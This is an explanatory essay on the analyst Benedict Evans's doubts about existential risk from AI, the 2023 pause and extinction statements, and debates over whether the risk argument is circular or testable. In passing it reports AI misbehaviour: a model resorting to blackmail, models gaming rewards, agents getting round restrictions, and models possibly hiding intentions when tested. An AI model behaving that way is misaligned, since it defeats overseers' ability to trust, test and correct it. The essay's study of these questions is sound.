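# Benedict Evans on existential risk from AI and the "doomer" label

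## Evans, the 2023 extinction warnings and the word "doomer"

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst who writes about what new technologies do to companies and markets, largely for people who have to decide what to build, buy or invest in. He started in investment banking, covering telecoms, and in 2014 joined the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a partner and analyst. He left in 2020, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), and now works from New York. In between, he returned to London and joined Mosaic, another venture firm, according to Mosaic's note on him in *AI and everything else*. His newsletter has about 175,000 subscribers. In *What matters in tech?*, he lists Alphabet, Amazon, Visa and Vodafone among the companies he has recently presented to.

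Evans is also a well-known doubter of existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He argues that nobody knows whether the risk is real, and that AI will by default become ordinary software, as earlier waves of automation did. People who take the risk seriously are called safety-minded writers below. Their critics often call them "doomers", an informal and usually dismissive name.

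The argument concerns large language models (LLMs) and artificial general intelligence (AGI). An LLM learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. AGI is a proposed AI that would match people across most mental tasks. Definitions vary, which is part of the dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sets a higher standard, describing AGI as "systems that are generally smarter than humans". The newspaper essay *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* repeats that description. When the public warnings of 2023 appeared, experts disagreed about whether bigger LLMs would lead to AGI.

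### The two warnings

The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. The demand was narrower than this language suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would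 not affect most AI research or any product already on the market.

The letter now has 31,810 signatures. The forum post *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* highlights the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories. It also says the form did too little to keep out false names, so the total deserves less weight than the well-known signatories.

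The second warning, issued on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, was a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was deliberately short. Signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, thought a long list of interventions would dilute the message. Hendrycks also deliberately chose "extinction" over "existential risk", which he said in a magazine article reposted by Low (2023) "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people".

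This time the organisers checked signatories' identities by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and both authors of the standard AI textbook. It adds that no leader of Meta had signed.

### What Evans said, and when

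No comment by Evans on either warning has surfaced from the months when they appeared, though he was publishing steadily. Episode descriptions for Evans and Cowan-Brown's *Another Podcast* from March to June 2023 cover GPT-4, copyright, TikTok and Apple's new headset, but mention neither warning. These two-line descriptions leave out most of each half-hour conversation, and his view of the warnings at the time remains unknown.

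Evans's earliest dated remark on AGI is an aside in *AI and the automation of work*, an essay from 2 July 2023, about a month after the extinction statement. The essay argues that LLMs will destroy and create work much as typewriters and spreadsheets did. Evans concedes that a machine that made no errors and could do anything a person can do would break this pattern, and writes that "we might have bigger problems than middle-class employment". He does not say what those problems would be. He observes that computer scientists will argue about AGI on YouTube for three hours at a time without knowing the answer, and says that as an analyst he can only analyse what can be known.

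By December 2023, AGI had its own chapter in Evans's annual presentation, *AI, and everything else*, filling eleven of nearly ninety slides. Evans (2023) calls AGI "a thought experiment as much as a technology". One slide covers the crisis at OpenAI the month before, when the board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Evans sums up "the OpenAI mess" as "Slow down and worry" against "speed up and worry". This is a common reading of the affair, but the board's public complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it, which concerns trust more than pace. The summary also presents two positions as two temperaments, as does the chapter's last slide, where Evans asks how "you, personally" prefer to think about risk.

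A few weeks later, just after New Year, Evans made his sharpest comments in an interview, Contagious' *Benedict Evans*. He says that the AGI conversation reminds him a little of the one about crypto, with "a lot of very cultish people talking to each other" who treat their conclusions as obvious and everyone else as an idiot. Later he predicts that AI will "just be software", and adds, "Unless, of course, it goes to AGI and kills us all." Contagious put the joke in its headline, but Evans never argues in the interview that this cannot happen.

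Evans (2024) sets out his views most fully in *Ways to think about AGI*, an essay of 4 May 2024. He asks what to make of "a fundamentally unknown and unknowable risk" when the only thing the experts have in common is that they don't know. He draws comparisons with theology and the Apollo programme, doubts that anything could be done, and prefers the answer that "life will go on". This is also where he uses the word "doomer" at length.

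His later comments are mostly about how big a change AI is and how fast it is coming. In Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, he described himself as a "centrist" who thinks AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but no more than that. When an essay on the accelerating pace of AI went viral in early 2026, Evans (2026) told his newsletter's readers to read it, "not to agree, but to see the psychology". The essay was not about extinction, but the habit of mind is the same as in the OpenAI slide.

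### Who counts as a doomer

*Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a 2023 letter by the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, had already used the label "doomer" against the side that wanted a pause when Evans wrote his 2024 essay. Evans is fairly careful with the term at first, writing "the so-called 'doomers'", but a paragraph later he drops both "so-called" and the quotation marks. He defines doomers as people who see a real risk of AGI "emerging spontaneously from current research", think it could threaten humanity and want urgent government action.

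"Spontaneously" is the weak point of that definition, because it would lead a reader who knows the position only from Evans to think it depends on an accident. The usual fear is that companies will build what they are trying to build and then fail to control it. The pause letter criticized a race, which people run on purpose, and OpenAI had announced AGI as its goal. Some safety-minded writers do also worry that abilities will appear in a model before anyone expects them.

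The rest of the definition is accurate but very wide, because "a real risk" covers estimates from a few per cent to near certainty. Several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, seem to put the chance of catastrophe this century above 80% unless the world agrees to pause. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and offers 1% to 40% as an example. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the median respondent in the largest survey of machine learning researchers on the subject, from 2023, gave at least a 5% chance that AGI would end in existential catastrophe.

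These people want different policies. Someone who puts the risk at 80% has reason to demand a worldwide ban and to regard anything less as a waste of time. MacAskill's camp favours many partial measures that each help a little. Someone who puts it at 5% may want little more than research and testing. The objection that such confidence is unjustified, for example, could work against the person at 80% but not the person at 5%, who has claimed hardly any confidence. Evans holds that nobody knows the risk, so he is not well placed to rule out 5%.

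Signing the extinction statement does not settle who counts as a "doomer" either. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, signed it and then wrote, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He did think that catastrophic risk from AI and robotics was worth worrying about, and he resolved to "learn not to sign on to group statements". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, appears as a signatory in the forum list *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, yet a podcast host titled an interview with him "Against AI Doomerism". Aaronson protested in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that his views were "a bit more complicated" than that.

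Others object that the word hides the work they do. The essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* said that slowing AI down was the only policy on which doomers mostly agreed. One reader on LessWrong, a forum where many safety-minded writers publish, asked why it hardly mentioned research on making AI safe. At least one blogger on that side has proposed a label in return, "Faithers", for the unworried. The meaning of "doomer" has also grown looser. Wealthsimple's 2026 article on Evans, *Avoiding AI Will Not Help You in the Long Run*, uses "doomers" for people who exaggerate how fast AI will eliminate jobs. The article is paraphrasing, so this usage may be the magazine's rather than his, but it can apply to someone with no opinion on extinction.

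Evans is more precise than many critics in separating the fear that an AGI might destroy or control humanity from what he calls "more quotidian concerns", such as face recognition by governments, biased systems and deepfakes. Either could be real without the other, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the other. The extinction statement also keeps them separate, but the pause letter lists propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of civilisation, and supports its claim of profound risk partly with a well-known paper on the present harms of language models. Still, Evans goes a little too far in calling the two kinds of concern "quite independent", because misuse and catastrophe can be the same event. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help could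 probably do sooner.

### Cults, crypto and company interests

Evans's "cultish" remark was about the AGI conversation as a whole, including people who long for AGI as well as people who dread it, and the passage does not mention extinction. His comparison with crypto is about the manner of a closed circle that is certain of itself and contemptuous of outsiders. He does not think crypto was empty. In April 2023, after the crash, his podcast's description of an episode on crypto and the metaverse said the reasons for finding them interesting "haven't really changed".

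Agreement among people who read one another and go to the same parties is worth less than agreement among strangers, because they may all share the same mistake. Insularity is therefore a fair reason to give less weight to the number of people who agree, but not to reject their argument, which is only as good as its premises. The charge of insularity also fits the 2023 signatories poorly, since they included a climate scientist at Rutgers, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, a former president of Estonia and professors at several Chinese universities. Ng, who opposed the pause, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that the signatories included "AI scientists who I really respect", though his headline said he did not get it.

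Evans is fairer about motives than his tone suggests. He writes that some of the alarm comes from "self-interested companies seeking barriers to competition", which call the technology very dangerous while building it as fast as they can, "but plenty of it is sincere". Lazar and colleagues are more suspicious of the industry leaders who signed, and distrust anyone who wants to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They argue that these leaders are the people best placed to gather power through AI, and that the regulations they have called for would entrench them.

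The suspicion is reasonable, especially about the extinction statement, which contains no argument. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says its purpose was partly to make widely known how many experts were worried, so the signatories' interests affect how much weight it deserves. But the theory explains only some of the signatures. The statement asked for no licence or rule, so it raised no barrier by itself. The incentives were reversed for the pause letter, because the halt it sought above GPT-4 would have held back the leader, OpenAI, and given time to rivals such as Stability AI, whose chief executive signed.

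The signatories' affiliations are a rough guide to their interests. Of the first fifty names on the center's list, about twenty work for companies that build AI, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI. About twenty others give only a university or public research institute. They include Bengio, Russell, Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google earlier that month. Affiliations don't show every interest, since academics also consult, own shares and compete for grants. The signatories with the least to gain, such as the climate scientist, also tend to know the least about machine learning. But Bengio, Russell and Barto know the field as well as anyone, and a wish to shut out OpenAI's competitors does not explain why they signed.

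Evans has interests too. His clients include Alphabet and Amazon, which sell AI, and his former firm invests in it. Anyone who discounts a laboratory chief's signature because of the chief's interests should also discount Evans's views a little, and then consider his arguments.

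## Whether the case for extinction risk is circular or untestable

Critics often call the argument for extinction risk circular, untestable and speculative all at once, but these are separate objections. An argument is circular when its premises assume its conclusion. A claim is untestable when no possible observation would count against it. A claim may also be speculative because the answer is unknown, even if nobody has argued badly. In 1900, for example, nobody knew whether there was life on Mars, but the claim that there was life there was neither circular nor untestable.

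In his May 2024 essay, Evans says that people who start from an alarming picture of AGI have "just begged the question". He also says, at greater length, that nobody knows what general intelligence is or how near LLMs are to it. Other critics, above all the founders of the AI company Mechanize, say that the argument for extinction risk is unfalsifiable, but Evans does not.

No known reply to the essay from a safety-minded writer names Evans. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #63*, a very long survey of AI news from the week after the essay appeared, links to some bad metaphors for AI in Reason magazine but does not mention Evans. Answers to his points therefore have to come from people who were arguing about them with someone else.

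### The argument, premise by premise

Evans sets out the argument he is attacking in one long sentence, which comes apart into four steps:

1. AGI would equal people in every way except for having a body, and would even have awareness, emotions and rights.
2. With more computing power it would become far more intelligent, and there is plenty of computing power to spare.
3. It could immediately break out of any controls.
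4. It would therefore be dangerous.

Only the claim that AGI equals people is a definition. Evans writes that his opponents "presume" the growth in intelligence and the escape, but an unsupported premise doesn't by itself make an argument circular. The escape premise comes closest to being circular. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, so anyone who assumes that AGI will break out of any controls has assumed most of the conclusion. Evans would be right to criticize that argument, but he doesn't quote anyone who makes it.

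The argument that safety-minded writers publish does not require a machine to have awareness, emotions or rights. A chess program beats people without any of them. The argument also has a premise about the machine's goals, which Evans leaves out. It needs this premise because an AGI that escaped control might do no harm if it wanted what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the premise two chapters of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. S.K., a LessWrong user who summarised the book chapter by chapter, reports their view that a model's goals match, at best, whatever its training happened to reward, and that those goals are hard to predict and unlikely to suit human flourishing. The book came out after Evans's essay, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same premise central to *Superintelligence* ten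 years before the essay.

### Anselm's proof

Evans compares this reasoning to a proof of God's existence by Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk. In Evans's version, Anselm showed that "if you define God as something that exists", you have proved that God exists but will persuade nobody.

Anselm's argument was subtler than that, because he defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, which does not mention existence. He argued that even someone who denies God understands this phrase, so such a being exists at least in that person's mind. But a being that also existed in reality would be greater. If God existed only in the mind, we could therefore conceive of something greater than God, which contradicts the definition. The weak point is the extra premise that existing in reality makes a thing greater. Immanuel Kant attacked this premise in the eighteenth century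 by denying that existence is a property that adds anything to a thing. Evans says it took philosophers centuries to work out why the proof fails. That is fair as a description of Kant's objection, but a monk named Gaunilo had already objected in Anselm's lifetime that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island.

The comparison does show that defining AGI cannot bring it into existence or make it arrive sooner, and Evans is right to warn against treating it as inevitable because the concept is clear. The extinction argument, however, is only that a machine with certain abilities and goals will be dangerous if companies build it. Whether they will build it is a separate question, which people answer by looking at budgets, chips and test results. AGI also differs from Gaunilo's island because several well-funded firms are trying to build AGI.

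### Whether the premises are only definitions

The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that the premises about greater intelligence and escape are claims about the world, supported by their own arguments. The Deep Dish, a blog by someone who used to believe the extinction argument and is now much less worried, still lists the argument's parts as separate claims. One is that there is no reason to think the human brain is the upper limit of intelligence.

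The simplest argument for that claim rests on speed and copying. A reader of The Argument, an online magazine, points out that nerve signals travel at about 200 miles per hour and electricity at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. Software is also easy to copy, given enough computing power, so one digital Einstein could become millions. This argument deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it does not require AI to be more intelligent than people. Evans suggests that AGI might be "much faster but no more intelligent" than a person, as one way it could differ from the frightening picture. But a million tireless engineers working at many times human speed would have great power even if none was a genius.

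Zvi offers weaker evidence. He cites a study of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, in which the relationship between cognitive scores and earnings was steepest among the top earners. From this he concludes that intelligence past the human level will have increasing returns, but earnings among Nordic men are little evidence about minds outside the human range. The top one per cent of earners also scored only about one standard deviation above the middle, which Zvi attributes to poor tests.

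The programmer Maciej Cegłowski objects that intelligence is not a single ability. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats his example of Stephen Hawking, who was brilliant but could not have talked a cat into a carrier. This is a good answer to the claim that a clever enough machine can do anything. It is a weaker answer to the narrower claim that a machine could surpass people at engineering, hacking and persuasion, which might be enough to cause extinction. Evans similarly says that a general intelligence might be useful but no cleverer than a dog. That has proved a poor description of where LLMs were heading, since they have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though Evans could reply that calculators were superhuman at mathematics too.

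The best critics of the premise that AI would escape control dispute it rather than call it a definition. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), reject the idea that engineers will get only one try at making a superhuman AI safe. They see a long continuum between a powerless system and one that could take over the world, and place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody could easily switch it off, but it could not wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, where people will find and fix problems. S.K. replies that these fixes may not show what they seem to show, because the best models can probably tell when someone is testing them, and a model that knows it cannot yet escape has little reason to try. This is a good reason to take the premise seriously, but it supports a weaker claim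 than Evans's wording, since a model that hides its intentions in tests is still far from one that can "immediately" defeat "any" control.

The premise about goals rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI equally odd preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act only on the genome, which holds nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like a human upbringing, and most people raised to believe that lending money at interest is wrong do believe it. A commenter on their essay at the Effective Altruism Forum objects that developers choose only a simple scoring rule, short enough to fit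 into DNA, and gradient descent works out the adjustments from that rule. This is a good objection, because being able to adjust every connection helps developers only if they know which adjustments to make.

The reply therefore answers the charge of circularity. Freddie deBoer, another sceptic, wrote a post called *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* and denied in the rest of its title that the event can happen, which would make no sense if the event were true by definition. The reply does not show that the premises are true, and the one about escape has the least support. Evans also complains more broadly that "you cannot create knowledge" by reasoning from first principles. As stated, this goes too far, because in the same essay he says that Isaac Newton could have worked out from the specifications whether a moon rocket would get there, which is also reasoning from first principles.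 But observation had confirmed Newton's principles, and nobody has confirmed a theory of how superhuman machines behave.

### Theologians, mortgages and surveys

Without a tested theory, people ask the experts. Evans objects that surveying AI scientists doesn't create certainty, just as surveying theologians wouldn't settle the nature of God. He compares this to banks bundling risky home loans and selling them as top-rated bonds, which he calls "another attempt to produce certainty by averaging uncertainty".

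The 5% median mentioned earlier comes from a 2023 survey that the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024. The 2,778 respondents, all researchers who had published at leading AI venues, estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. When the question specified a human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

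Evans's comparison with mortgages is stronger than he makes it sound, because it shows when averaging fails. Averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. If each of *n* estimates has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Suppose each researcher is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. With independent errors, the average of 2,778 answers would be wrong by about 0.2 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be wrong by about 7 points, and asking a million more researchers would hardly help. AI researchers read the same papers and have never seen a superhuman AI, so their errors about extinction are surely correlated. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the same objection, warning that any number of experts with the same biases is a poor substitute for evidence.

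But mortgages are an odd example to use in arguing that people should worry less. The bonds failed because house prices fell across the country at once and the loans went bad together, so the bonds were much more dangerous than their ratings implied. Experts who share an error can underestimate a risk as easily as overestimate it. The comparison to theologians fits better, at least on the question of extinction, where researchers get no feedback. When researchers predict what next year's models will do, they are often wrong but soon find out.

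Evans is right that 5% is not a measurement. It reflects what informed people believe, and it is good evidence that they disagree, but their disagreement is not evidence of safety. There is similar confusion about a more recent survey, in which 76% of experts called it unlikely that current methods would lead to AGI. A comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that many of those experts could still have put the chance at 10% or more. A 10% chance is too high to dismiss when the outcome could be catastrophic.

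### How far away the moon is

Evans prefers to compare AGI with the Apollo programme. Its engineers had theories of gravity and rockets and knew how far away the moon was, so they could calculate what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger. He says people building LLMs have "no equivalents". They can see that the models are improving, but cannot plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line to show when ChatGPT will catch up. He admits that the analogy is flawed because a failed moon shot could not have ended humanity.

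"No equivalents" was already too strong in 2024. Researchers had found scaling laws, formulas that predict how much better a model will get at guessing the next word as its size and training data grow. They could predict fairly well how a model 25% bigger would do by that measure. But they could not predict which new abilities the improvement would bring, which matters more for Evans's purpose.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then drew something close to the missing chart, with people and ChatGPT on the same scale. In March 2025 it published results from a set of tasks, mostly in software, that it had timed skilled people doing. For each AI model, it worked out the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour for the best model at the time. It is much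 longer for later models.

METR's measurements still don't show how far away AGI is. Its tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much human work, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for handing over a job. The main problem is that no point on the scale marks AGI. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, describes the difficulty this way: "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." In an exchange of comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader doubts that "as smart as humans" means anything definite, since AI is far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. The reply is that extrapolating trends has a good record, from computer chips to solar panels, and an especially good one in AI. Both can be right, because a trend can be reliable even if no point on it marks AGI.

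A chart of abilities also leaves out a model's goals and whether anyone can control it, so METR's results bear on the premise about growing intelligence and hardly at all on the others. They do weaken a conclusion that readers may draw from the Apollo analogy, that "we don't know how far away the moon is" means it is probably far. Evans himself says that LLMs "do seem to be getting close".

### Whether anything could count against it

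Cegłowski, in the talk that Boing Boing describes, calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" and says that it can't be tested by experiment. Barnett and colleagues make this objection in more detail. They say that a theory about how training shapes AI should predict something about existing models, and that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. Like Evans, they compare such a theory to theology, by which they mean long chains of abstract reasoning about ideal, immensely powerful beings.

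The book's online appendix does cite misbehavior by current models. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, another model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, whereas the theory predicts alien ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would let us suspect that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

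The cookie analogy is weak because we know from long experience that almost no colleagues are poisoners, whereas nobody has any experience of superhuman AI. The essay also calls the theory unfalsifiable, but if human-like vices and an absence of plots count against it, as the essay argues, then it is falsifiable. The fairer complaint is that the theory's defenders accept misbehaviour as support and explain good behaviour away. S.K. does this when he replies that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so none has anything to gain from plotting. He may well be right, but then the absence of plots is not evidence for or against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The theory's critics have a similar habit. Another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay complains that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as a toy.

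Some safety-minded writers answer that a forecast can be tested only against a rival forecast. The prediction that AI would become general and act on its own was easy to test against the views of people who expected neither. The prediction of extinction can't yet be tested against the views of people who expect the same machines but a better outcome. Their forecast is equally untestable for now, so untestability is no reason to prefer it. Sceptics reply that anyone who foresees an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky to look. This is a strong objection to someone who is 99% sure of extinction, because such confidence implies a detailed understanding that should yield other predictions. Like the charge of overconfidence, it is a weak objection to someone who puts the risk at 5%.

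The charge of untestability applies to Evans as well. He says that AI will, by default, become "just" more software. He also tells the old joke that AI is whatever doesn't work yet, and imagines people looking at the general intelligence of some future ChatGPT and saying, "That's not AGI, it's just software!" If software of any ability can be just software, no advance in ability will count against his prediction. In a post that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky asked sceptics to name the least impressive thing that future versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of biological molecules, would never do, and to be "bold and falsifiable". The answers included folding the laundry, which was a joke, and making a safe drug that reverses ageing.

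Forecasts about the road to AGI are easier to check than forecasts about how AI will behave. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a forecaster admits having expected gold-medal mathematics to take about twice as long as it did. On behaviour, AI companies and outside evaluators documented agents in 2026 that got round restrictions and took actions nobody had intended. This is evidence against the view that AI would only ever do as it was told. But it does little to decide between Yudkowsky and Barnett and colleagues, because Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success, among the most plausible future risks.

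No one needed a theory of extinction to expect it, either. A third commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight stretch.

A better test of the two views is whether fixes keep working as models get stronger. Barnett and colleagues point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and patching problems, and they expect this to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the patches to fail once a model is strong enough to resist correction. If attempts to evade oversight become rarer as models get stronger, even when the models have no sign that they are being monitored, that should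 count against Yudkowsky and Soares well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

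## What to do about a risk nobody can measure

Near the end of his 2024 essay, Evans moves from whether the danger is real to how to respond to it, asking, "if you can't know, do you worry, or shrug?" Just before this, he quotes a 1934 P. G. Wodehouse novel whose narrator has read in the paper that scientists want to split the atom and have no idea whether this will turn out all right.

Evans's response to the risk is to shrug. He mentions Pascal's wager only as half-forgotten undergraduate philosophy. He says a giant meteorite could only do harm, whereas automation has mostly been very good for people over the past 200 years. He also doubts that worrying would achieve anything, since "you can't ban mathematics". He admits that his answer is a preference, but anyone deciding whether to regulate AI also needs a reason.

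### Whether ignorance is reassuring

The main reply to this attitude predates the essay and was addressed to the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. Scott Alexander responded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine.

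Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty would not be comforting. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade, converts or uranium, would not show that the chance of their killing us is 1%, because we would have no reason to think the possibilities were equally likely.

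Alexander is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. By that rule, "AI will kill everyone" gets 50%. But if we divide the probability equally among AI killing everyone, enslaving everyone or doing neither, extinction gets a third. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, the same problem he has just found in Cowen's argument. Ignorance alone therefore can't justify a low estimate or Alexander's own 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot.

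Cowen also had a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. He argued for going ahead despite the danger because he thought the long period of stability Americans had enjoyed was ending anyway, AI might help with other existential risks, and China would not wait if America did. He also supported AI safety research and had funded some of it. Evans comes closer to the fallacy when he moves from "we don't know" to "life will go on", although he could answer that his confidence comes from the history of automation.

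### The argument from 1%

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to assume as little as possible. He argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. He says we should therefore allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

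The 1% is the chance of building the machine. If such a machine had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%. Chappell's argument requires only that this be too high to ignore.

He posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, and it met strong resistance. fergusq (2026), an AI researcher, replied that superintelligence is unlikely in any given decade. Progress in LLMs is no evidence for it, fergusq argued, because LLMs cannot work out what they are missing and learn it. Even if the chance were 1%, fergusq thought AI safety would be a poor cause to fund, since companies, universities and governments already take it seriously and nobody can study a machine that does not exist. Another commenter put the risk of extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, and knew of no quantitative modelling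 that suggested otherwise.

The point about funding matters to a donor choosing between causes, but it does not give a government reason to do nothing. Researchers can also study the agents that already get round restrictions, even if these are poor stand-ins for a superintelligence. No modelling supports an estimate of one in ten million either. Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) cites a 2010 paper by Toby Ord and colleagues on how estimates this small can be "dwarfed by the chance that the argument itself is flawed". Suppose the reasoning behind the estimate has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the true risk is 1%. That alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the original estimate.

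In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to this sort of reasoning because it gives a claim a "nontrivial" probability without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a terrible future, such as one in which everybody is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and demand that we give it a probability of 1%. Chappell replies that Thorstad can't treat his own starting assumptions as the default and expect only those who disagree to defend theirs. Thorstad is right that a number needs support. But AGI differs from the carol scenario because large companies are trying to build it and many of the researchers who know the technology best are worried about it. Those facts make the risk worth taking seriously, though they don't show that its probability is 1%.

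### What the missing number decides

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and removes 1% of whatever risk of extinction AI poses. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × the risk × 1%, so the cost per life saved depends heavily on the size of the risk.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
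| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $125 million |

American regulators generally accept a safety rule that costs up to about $10 million for each death it prevents. By that standard, the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above roughly one in 80,000, so it would be easily justified at a risk of 1% but not at one in a million.

This is awkward for safety-minded writers, because they cannot show which row of the table we are in. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests a range of 0.1% to 5% for all existential risks this century and admits that "these are all basically made-up numbers". Waiting will not settle it either. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on Chappell's later argument, points out that if no AGI arrives in the next decade, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it a 0.002% chance can both still claim to have been right. The measure's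 effect is just as uncertain as the risk, since it might do nothing, or make things worse by giving the lead to less careful developers.

It is at least as much of a problem for Evans, because shrugging off the risk is also a decision. In this example, that decision makes sense only if the risk is below one in 80,000 or the measure doesn't work. Someone who says nobody knows the risk can't claim to know it is that low.

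His point about benefits is stronger. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a measure that delays this by a year leads to 600,000 more deaths. That is most of the number of lives the measure saves even if the risk is 1%, and far more than it saves if the risk is 0.1%. This is a serious argument against slowing all AI development. It is a weak argument against research, testing and incident reporting, which need not cause much delay.

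### Pascal's wager and ordinary risks

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that we should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite and we give up little by believing. One standard objection is that some other god might punish us for it. Another is that an infinite reward makes the probability irrelevant, so anyone who promises a large enough reward can make us do anything.

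Some arguments about AI do have this form. They multiply a tiny chance of success by the septillions of people who might live in the distant future. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls such reasoning silly, but points out that people who work on AI safety usually put the risk of extinction at 10%, 20% or more. Its author guesses about 1%. A commenter replies that critics call the argument a Pascal's wager because of the septillions, whatever the chance of extinction. That is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on that number, but the table above counts only people alive today.

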